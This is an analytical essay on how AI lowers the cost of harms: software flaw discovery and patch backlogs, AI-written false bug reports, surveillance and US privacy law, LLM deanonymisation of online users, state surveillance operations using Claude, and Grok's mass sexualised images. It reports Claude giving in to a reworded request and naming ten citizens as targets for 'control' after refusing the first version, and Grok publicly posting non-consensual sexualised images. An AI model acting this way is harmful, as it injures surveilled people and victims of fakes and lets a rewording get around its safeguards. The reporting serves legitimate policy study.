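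In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. The search for software flaws was one of their examples.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw in a program, independently of each other. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which is a share *p*(1 − *p*) of all flaws. While each side finds fewer than half of the flaws, more searching by both sides helps attackers, because defenders still miss most of what attackers find. Once each side finds more than half, further searching helps defenders, because they have already fixed most of what attackers find.

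This assumes that everybody installs every fix. If a share *u* of systems never receives any, attackers can use all the flaws they find on those systems. Averaged over all systems, the usable share of flaws becomes *p*(1 − *p*) + *up*². For 100 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if all systems get fixes | If a tenth never do | If half never do |
|---|---|---|---|
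| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

If a tenth of systems never receive fixes, defenders still gain from heavy searching by both sides, but much less than before. If half never do, the number of usable flaws keeps rising however hard both sides search. In that case, better discovery tools never favour defenders overall, although owners who install fixes still benefit.

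A figure of half may be realistic for some software. Greig's article on the August discovery cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that roughly 50 per cent of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a fix. It also cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15 per cent) used old versions that PHP's developers no longer repair. Fixes may be even less common for little-used software. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

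The model leaves out several things. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI will often find the same flaws, as Calif and OpenAI did, which favours defenders on systems that receive fixes. On systems that don't receive fixes, publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them a flaw they had not found. Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee a working exploit, as the millions of failed attempts on PHP showed.

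### The wave of fixes

Systems that do get a fix remain exposed until someone installs it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects AI to cause a "forced correction" of weaknesses that software makers have left in their products for years. Computer Weekly quotes him warning organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to all kinds of software.

Suppose a company can test and install 20 fixes a month, and AI raises the number it receives from 20 to 40. After six months it has a backlog of 120. If it installs fixes in the order they arrive, a new one waits six months, even though the people who found the flaws all wanted to repair them. The company can install the most urgent fixes first, but that helps less if AI makes more of the flaws exploitable.

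Installing fixes automatically would save much of this time. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC recommends "update by default", except for safety-critical systems, where a faulty update could be dangerous. The NCSC also says that fixes alone are not enough and that software makers should adopt safer designs. Some old technology may never get a fix, and The Record reports the agency's warning that such products may no longer be viable if nobody can secure them.

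Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for new software, whose makers can look for flaws before anyone installs it, and for products that update themselves. It is much weaker for old websites, forgotten devices and programs that nobody maintains. If defenders keep up, discoveries of old flaws should eventually decline because there are only so many to find, but until then attackers can search the same code.

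### False reports

Defenders must also deal with reports of flaws that do not exist. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, and AI has made convincing reports very easy to write. The best-known case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its bug bounty, a programme that paid people for reporting security flaws.

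Stenberg said that the bounty had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. But the share of genuine reports had fallen from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent, so the volunteers had to read an average of more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

The bounty had made careless reporting profitable. With an average payment of about $1,150, a report with even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth about $11.50 to its sender, and an AI-written report can cost less than that to produce. Ending the payments removed that incentive, but it also removed a reward for careful work. Stenberg did not object to AI itself, and had fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher found with AI tools in 2025.

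PHP's maintainers have had similar trouble. Daubois (2026) wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team had published 15 flaws since 1 July and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Those reports were not necessarily all written with AI, and some led to useful improvements. But Daubois complained that it takes as long to rule out an AI-written report of an unreproducible crash as to confirm a real flaw.

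Mistakes hurt an attacker much less than they hurt a maintainer. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if a tenth of attempted attacks fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses about a tenth of the possible gain. A maintainer who skips a tenth of the reports might miss the one that describes a serious flaw.

The PHP team now uses an OpenAI system to test reports and group duplicates, but a person still judges every report and writes or reviews every fix. Whittaker notes that reports are increasing while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

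## Watching and identifying people

Surveillance used to need a very large staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 unofficial informants. The country had about 16 million people, so roughly one resident in 60 was an employee or informant. At the same ratio of full-time staff to residents, the United States today would have about 1.9 million secret police.

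### The cost of following someone

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to track one suspect day and night for 28 days. They put an agent's time at about $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, unnoticed | $250 | $168,000 |
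| Five cars, unnoticed | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

A beeper makes a car easier to follow, but two agents must still stay close enough to pick up its signal, so using one costs only about 60 per cent less than tailing the car with five others. A GPS device takes about four hours of work to fit and remove, however long it stays on the car. The police can track 770 people by GPS for the price of tailing one person with five cars.

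Under the same assumptions, keeping five agents on one person around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week, or about 17 agents working 50 hours each. If all 91,000 Stasi employees had done nothing else, they could have followed about 5,400 people at once, or one resident in 3,000. The Stasi covered far more people for the same effort by using informants, opening letters and tapping phones.

Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of collecting locations, but somebody still had to study them, and GPS increased that work. Carlini argued that governments and companies can already record almost everything people do and have lacked only the means to process it, because human analysts are expensive. Language models can do much of that analysis. Carlini also worried that automatic enforcement of the kind Schneier described would reach petty offences. Most drivers sometimes break the speed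 limit and get away with it, because a police officer has to see them and decide to stop them.

### Practical obscurity, Jones and Carpenter

US courts have had to decide whether making observation easier can violate privacy when each observation was already lawful. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists wanted the FBI's summary of one man's criminal record. Much of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations, but the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold the summary. Without the summary, a reporter would have had to search local files all over the country, and the Court held that the man had a privacy interest in this "practical obscurity".

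The case was about freedom of information, so the ruling protected the man from the press but not from the FBI, which kept its summary. The ruling also made a record of public events harder for journalists to get, which is a drawback of protecting obscurity.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983, in a case about police tracking a car with a radio beeper, that drivers could not reasonably expect privacy on public roads. In *Jones*, all nine justices found that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches. The majority relied on the narrow ground that officers had physically attached a device to the car. But five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that long-term tracking could itself invade privacy.

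Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, said that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. People could therefore reasonably expect not to be watched this way.

Alito's argument is open to several objections. He said the limit fell short of four weeks but not where, and he gave no figures for the costs on which the argument depended. The law professor Orin Kerr pointed out that very few people know how common any kind of surveillance is, so their expectations are a poor basis for a rule. A more basic objection is that if an officer may watch a public road, the police should be allowed to do the same thing more cheaply. This objection goes back to the 1983 case,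 in which the Court refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional.

Bankston and Soltani replied that efficiency is welcome, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. They proposed that a technique should count as a search if it costs less than a tenth as much as the one before it. Under this rule, GPS tracking easily counts as a search and beeper tracking doesn't, which matches how the Court treated them. They conceded that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also compares each technique only with the one before it, so two successive techniques that each cut the cost eightfold would both escape it, although together they would cut the cost 64-fold. Comparing each new AI model only with last year's can miss a large cumulative change in the same way.

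In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court adopted much of the reasoning from the separate opinions in *Jones*. Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records, containing almost 13,000 locations, from phone companies without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search, for which the police generally need a warrant.

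Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the records were cheap to obtain and covered nearly everyone. The police could also look up a person's movements from before they had any reason to suspect that person. No number of officers can follow someone retroactively, so recording everybody makes something new possible. This is a good example of what McKenna and Hartzog mean by "scale is different".

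Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that the records belonged to the phone companies. Earlier rulings had let the government obtain people's bank records without a warrant, and he saw no good reason to treat phone records differently. The majority kept its ruling narrow and said it did not call ordinary security cameras into question. The Fourth Amendment restrains only government bodies in the United States, so it offers no protection against a stalker, a private employer or a foreign state.

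### Identifying anonymous internet users

People who write online under a pseudonym rely on practical obscurity too. A patient investigator could sometimes identify them from details they let slip, but few pseudonymous writers are worth the hours it would take. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models remove that protection.

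The researchers mostly used people who had already made their identities public, so that they could check the AI's answers. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly, a recall of 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 per cent of its answers were right, a measure called precision. It gave no answer for nearly all the others.

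Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues say the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated human investigator hours. They did not give the task to any investigators, so that comparison is an estimate, and it is unknown how many of the 338 a person would have found. If a person needed three hours at $50 an hour, each attempt would cost $150, about 40 to 150 times the agent's cost.

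The researchers acknowledge that the recall figure is probably too high for people who are trying to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent correctly identified nine of 33 scientists, got two wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged these matches by hand, so the count is less certain.

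Larger tests compared whole collections of profiles. The system was set to answer only when it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its answers were right. It matched 45 per cent of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right person among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An older statistical method matched 0.1 per cent.

Recall was much lower for comments about films on the discussion site Reddit, at 2.8 per cent for the same precision. But people who wrote more were much easier to find. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

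In most of these tests, everybody the system looked for was there to be found. Outside a laboratory many people have no matching account, and each of them is a chance to accuse the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simplified notation is:

precision = *mt* ÷ (*mt* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Here *m* is the share of people who have a match, *t* is the share of those people whom the system identifies correctly, and *w* is the share whom it identifies as the wrong person. *f* is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. As an invented example, suppose *t* is 45 per cent and *w* and *f* are both 0.5 per cent. Then 99 per cent of the names the system gives are right if everyone has a match, but fewer than half are right if only one person in 100 has one.

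Users can avoid some of these errors by accepting fewer of the system's answers. The researchers calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could find about 9 per cent of the people who had one, and 90 per cent of the matches it reported would be correct. Some users may not take that care. Carlini, who advised on the study, doubted in the earlier essay that people in power would care about wrongly flagging one person in a few thousand.

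According to the researchers, the models mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would recognise. Identifying one person was therefore already feasible, and the models made it cheap. But no investigator could realistically search 89,000 accounts by hand for each of 987 people. The study does not show how often anyone does this to real people.

### Claude in state surveillance

Governments have already given language models other surveillance work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company found among users of its Claude models. The company linked most of them to states, with varying confidence.

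The system with the widest reach was in Mali, where a single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, and produces a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records, and the consultant had Claude remove that requirement from the part of the platform that writes the dossiers.

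Claude replaced the engineers in this case, not the analysts. The finished platform runs a different model on the intelligence service's own computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Anthropic says the service has deployed the platform, but doesn't say how many people it has targeted or what happened to them. The figure of 25 million SIM cards is the platform's potential reach, not the number of people investigated. There is good reason to expect abuse, because Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

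Evidence of actual use varies a lot across the other operations:

| Operation | Claude's part | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit | Wrote dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Thousands of investigations a month |
| Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people and helped an operator with no Arabic to recruit informants | Several days of contact with real targets |
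| Two Iranian security units | Built surveillance tools and analysed 155,216 tweets | One tool collected users' identities, and one unit picked out 39 opposition accounts |
| Commercial platform linked to the vendor S2T | Sorted social media users by location, group and politics | Still a pilot, with no evidence of later stages against real targets |

Of these cases, the Chinese religious affairs unit comes closest to allowing a comparison with manual work. It once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office. If each dossier took an analyst one day (a figure assumed for illustration), producing 2,000 dossiers a month would take about 100 analysts. Anthropic does not report how many dossiers the old teams produced, so the case shows a large saving in labour but not necessarily a large increase in surveillance.

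Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of the cases fit this view, because the targets came from communities that these governments had long watched. Lakana 360 fits less well, because it collects data on phone users in general. But Mali could perhaps have bought a similar system from a surveillance company, in which case Claude mainly changed the price.

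More dossiers do not automatically lead to more arrests, because police officers still have to question or detain people. Once analysts are no longer scarce, the number of officers may limit arrests instead. But surveillance can do harm without arrests or extra officers, because people who think the state reads their messages may stop writing to journalists or going to meetings.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such surveillance is. All of them involved Claude models below the company's most powerful class, so the people responsible evidently didn't need to wait for better AI.

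### Staff who refuse, leak or tire

Replacing analysts with software also removes people who might object. Carlini hopes that workers would refuse repugnant jobs, and surveillance staff could do the same or go to the press. An official who relies on software instead might see only the number of people deported and never look at the details of any case. Human analysts also get tired and bored, which limits how long they can watch and how much they notice.

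Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same idea to political power. Autocrats have had to persuade people to carry out their orders. If AI could do that work, they would need to persuade fewer people.

This check may never have been strong. The Stasi recruited tens of thousands of employees and operated for almost 40 years. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that received orders in 1942 to murder the Jews of a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 immediately accepted. An organisation can also select obedient staff and replace those who refuse.

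Leaks are harder to prevent than refusals, because one person can be enough to expose a secret. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for more than a decade, and nearly everyone who knew about it kept quiet. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists proof, and two years later Congress ended the programme in that form.

An abuse is more likely to leak when more staff know about it. If each of them has a one in 5,000 chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 86 per cent with 1,000 staff and 1 per cent with five. The history of obedient bureaucracies suggests that the chance per person is low, which makes the number of people more important. A state that reduces many teams to one office may therefore gain secrecy as well as save money.

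An AI model can also refuse, though Carlini predicted it never would. Claude declined to help the operation in Syria with covert interrogation, for example. It also refused to write a weekly report on suppressing dissent for a user linked to the Chinese police. But when the user reworded the request, Claude named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. A human analyst might also give in to a second request, but would remember the first and could tell someone.

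The company that runs the model can see and report what people do with it, as Anthropic did by publishing these cases. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes AI companies as unlikely intelligence agencies for this reason. The company can do this only while users run the model on its computers. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way, and nobody outside Mali's intelligence service can see what the model inside Lakana 360 is doing.

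### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A company can refuse on a larger scale by limiting what its customers may do. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

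Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the term "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and the company refused on 26 February. In March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days.

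In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, including mass domestic surveillance.

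The department wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose and did not trust Anthropic to let it. An appeals court in Washington accepted this concern by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary.

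The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. The law is an incomplete safeguard because it often permits surveillance that was harmless only while it was expensive. For example, US agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, despite Carpenter. But courts and elected politicians can close such gaps and are answerable to the public, whereas Anthropic is unelected. However, they can be slow to act. The Supreme Court decided Jones and Carpenter years after the police had started using the techniques at issue.

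The legal position remained mixed after the September ruling. In August, in a case about a separate designation, a federal judge in California had found that the department acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's views on the use of AI. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal in the Washington case. Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, and neither addressed whether it may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

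## Sexual images made without consent

Photo-editing software could produce fake sexual images before AI, but people had to learn the software and spend time on each picture, and most who might have wanted a fake of someone they knew never made one. The usual reply to worries about AI-made sexual images is that this software already existed, an argument Evans answered with the history of Napster.

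### Whom people targeted before 2023

Nobody has published good figures for how many images people made by hand or how long each one took. The earliest counts cover face-swapped videos, which already used AI but still required skill, a powerful computer and many pictures of the person shown. For *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the Dutch company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. On the sites that specialised in deepfake pornography, everyone shown was a woman, and 99 per cent of these women worked in entertainment.

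One of the largest forums for such videos hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to research cited in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The videos showed 3,800 people, or about 11 videos per person. The effort of making a video probably explains much of this concentration on a few famous people. Someone who spends a day on a video of an actress can show it to thousands of strangers, but hardly anyone would look for a video of the maker's colleague.

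The targets changed when making these images took less effort. In 2020 Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, reported on an automated service that altered photographs on request. Its users had publicly shared altered pictures of more than 100,000 women, and 63 per cent of users polled said they were interested in women they knew in real life. Ordinary people were therefore already victims before 2023, but mostly through a tool that had removed the manual work.

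### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X let users edit pictures on the site with one click. Many asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real people, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

The most quoted estimate is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or 190 a minute. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, and scaled up from the 12,995 that an AI classifier marked as sexualised.

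Others made separate counts. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* had two AI models examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images for the nonprofit AI Forensics and reported on them in *Grok Unleashed* (2025). The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

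| Count | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, about 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour |

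Because the sample was so large, the sampling error on the estimate of 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualised image matters much more. The Center counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the prompts or the original pictures, so its figure includes an unknown number of images that the person shown had agreed to, or that showed nobody real. The estimate is of images, and nobody has counted how many different people appeared in them. The Center campaigns against X's policies, and Musk has sued it, so it helps that a newspaper using a narrower definition still arrived at 1.8 million.

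The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be under 18 and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample does not support that wording, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the Center did not use the legal definition.

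The first response came in early January, when Grok's own account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Around 8 January, X restricted image generation to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly. The following week, X said it would stop everyone from using the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make such images in private.

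*X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) described research from June in which users could still produce such images. In September, a Canadian child-protection charity reported that Grok was still generating banned content. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

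### What photo editing never supplied

On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself edited with Grok. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Grok could already make images in the first period, so most of the increase came from the tool becoming easier to use and from heavy publicity, and very little came from new capabilities.

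Grok made the Center's 3 million images in 11 days, for users who needed no practice at editing photos. Suppose, using two invented figures, that only a tenth of the images were fakes of real people who had not agreed, and that a practised editor needs half an hour for each. Those 300,000 images would have taken an editor 150,000 hours, or about 75 editors working full time for a year.

In the harm formula, the number of actors rose because the work no longer took skill, and attempts per actor rose because each attempt took seconds. Someone with a passing grudge is more likely to type a sentence than to spend an evening making a fake. The effort also no longer depended on who the victim was. Conger and colleagues found that the people in Grok's images included well-known musicians and actresses, as well as women who appeared to be everyday users of the site.

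Each image probably did more damage too, at least on X. A person with photo-editing software still has to find somewhere to publish the result. Grok posted its images directly to X, where the victim's friends and colleagues might see them, often in response to a picture the victim had posted. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said earlier tools had never had this distribution or ease of use.

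Some of Grok's users would presumably have made such images with another tool if X had blocked these requests from the start. But the millions who were already on X did not have to look for one. Before the episode, Barrington (2025) argued in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* that generative AI had changed the scale and speed of such harms but not their nature, and the Grok figures fit that argument well.

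### Surveys of victims

Surveys give a better idea of how many people this happens to, although they miss victims who never find out. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), and 2.2 per cent said somebody had made or shared such images of them, or threatened to.

The rates are higher among young people. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. One in 17 said they had been a victim, and one in eight knew somebody who had. One in 17 is only about 70 of those surveyed, so the true rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. The survey took place in late 2024, more than a year before the Grok episode.

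School surveys often measure how many students have heard of an incident rather than how many were victims. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, found in *In Deep Trouble* (2024) that 15 per cent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the previous school year. In a school of 1,000 students, one incident that 150 of them heard about would produce the same figure. The finding still suggests that such incidents were no longer rare, and that an image can reach many of the people in a victim's daily life without becoming popular online.

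Politicians are easier to study because researchers know whom to look for. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women and four men to sexual deepfakes, and reported that one in six women members was affected. But only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. For the other 42, the researchers found things like pages that placed a member's portrait beside a link to an image generator, requests in forums, or search results for material that was no longer online.

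The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure, and about 3 per cent of women members had images online. Exposure can still do damage. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. It found that 22 per cent of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether. If many do leave, the public loses their work, and a count of images doesn't measure that loss.

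### Reports of images of children

Official counts have risen quickly, but they do not all measure the same thing. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies, recorded 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

Most of the last increase came from reports about AI training data, not from a rise in AI-made images. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had filed the vast majority of the more than 1 million AI-related reports in 2025, after finding suspected abuse material in data it had gathered for training AI. The reports contained too little information about where the material came from for investigators to act on.

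The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts assess the material themselves, found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better searching may explain part of this 260-fold rise, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

AI-made images add to the burden on the police that Kapoor and colleagues warned about. Investigators have to check them, because a realistic image may show a child who needs rescuing, and an altered one may show a real child who needs another kind of help. Checking images that took almost no time to make leaves investigators less time for other cases.

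### The Take It Down Act

The main US law on the subject, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, treats real and AI-made images alike. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Threatening to publish one can also be a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

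The equal treatment spares victims from having to prove how somebody made the image. But the Act punishes publishing and threats, not making an image and keeping it. It also applies only to images of nudity or sexual acts, and it covers fakes only if a reasonable person could not tell them from real pictures. It would not cover many of the images in the Center's count, which included swimwear. Barrington supports the Act's principle but considers the Act too broad in other respects and open to misuse, because people can file requests against lawful material.

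Removal limits how long each image stays up, so its effect depends on how many arrive:

images online = images posted per day × average days each stays up

The hypothetical tenth of Grok's output used earlier is about 27,000 images a day. If victims reported every image at once and X removed each after exactly 48 hours, about 55,000 would be online at any time. If people working by hand posted 100 a day, 200 would be online under the same rule. To get Grok's total down to 200, X would have to remove each image within about 11 minutes of its being posted.

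The 48 hours start only when somebody makes a request. If a victim takes a week to discover an image, it stays up for seven more days, which in this example would raise the total to about 245,000. Victims may never discover images that circulate in a private chat.

Once a platform has identified an image, its software can automatically recognise further uploads of the same file with almost no extra work. This works well when many people share a single real photograph, but much less well against a generator, which can produce a new picture of the same victim each time. Someone or something has to recognise each new picture before the software can match copies of it.

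X removed images more slowly than the law now requires. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still up on 15 January, at least a week after Grok posted them. Some images from deleted posts also remained available through direct links. Search engines cause a similar delay. Shultz and colleagues found search results for 26 members of the European Parliament that still pointed to websites the authorities had seized.

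### Proceedings and the EU ban

X's restriction in early January reduced the number of new images, which removal could not do. Regulators have been moving in the same direction, but slowly.

The UK regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October the case reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). After X changed its age checks, Ofcom narrowed the rest of the investigation to illegal content and how X handles complaints, but is still monitoring the age checks.

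On 3 December, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. X has published three annual assessments, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok, its built-in chatbot. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission therefore has to decide whether a platform may leave a built-in chatbot out of its assessment. Vergnolle thinks it may not.

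On 2 December the EU also began banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against this use (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the ban will be harder to enforce against these sites than against X, because many of their operators are anonymous or based outside the EU. Some people can also run open models on their own computers. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Shultz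 and colleagues want payment companies and web hosts to share the responsibility.

The ten sites had 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. They lack X's built-in audience, but users can share the images with audiences they already have, as a student could in a class group chat.

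## Political propaganda

Propaganda has no effect unless somebody pays attention to it, whereas a fake sexual image can harm its victim even if only a few classmates see it. AI has not given people more time to read. If attention limits propaganda's influence, a propagandist who publishes ten times as much may influence hardly anyone new.

### The Internet Research Agency

The best-known operation from before language models was run by the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. According to press reports that Musser (2023) used in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, the agency had about 600 employees in 2014 and a budget of roughly $10 million, probably half of it for pay. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality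 content for election disinformation operations* puts the team behind the 2016 campaign at 400 people. At its peak, the team published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups.

That is only 2.5 items per person per week. Yet the agency reportedly expected staff who ran Twitter accounts to post at least five tweets an hour, and at that rate five people could write 1,000 in a working week. Either the count leaves out most of the agency's posts, or most of the work wasn't writing.

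Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's material. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied who saw the agency's Twitter posts and whether the posts changed their views. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts in those users' feeds.

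In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average of four is misleading because, over the whole campaign, 1 per cent of users received 70 per cent of the Russian posts, and 10 per cent received 98 per cent. If the last month followed the same pattern, the other 90 per cent of users got about one Russian post every 11 days. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

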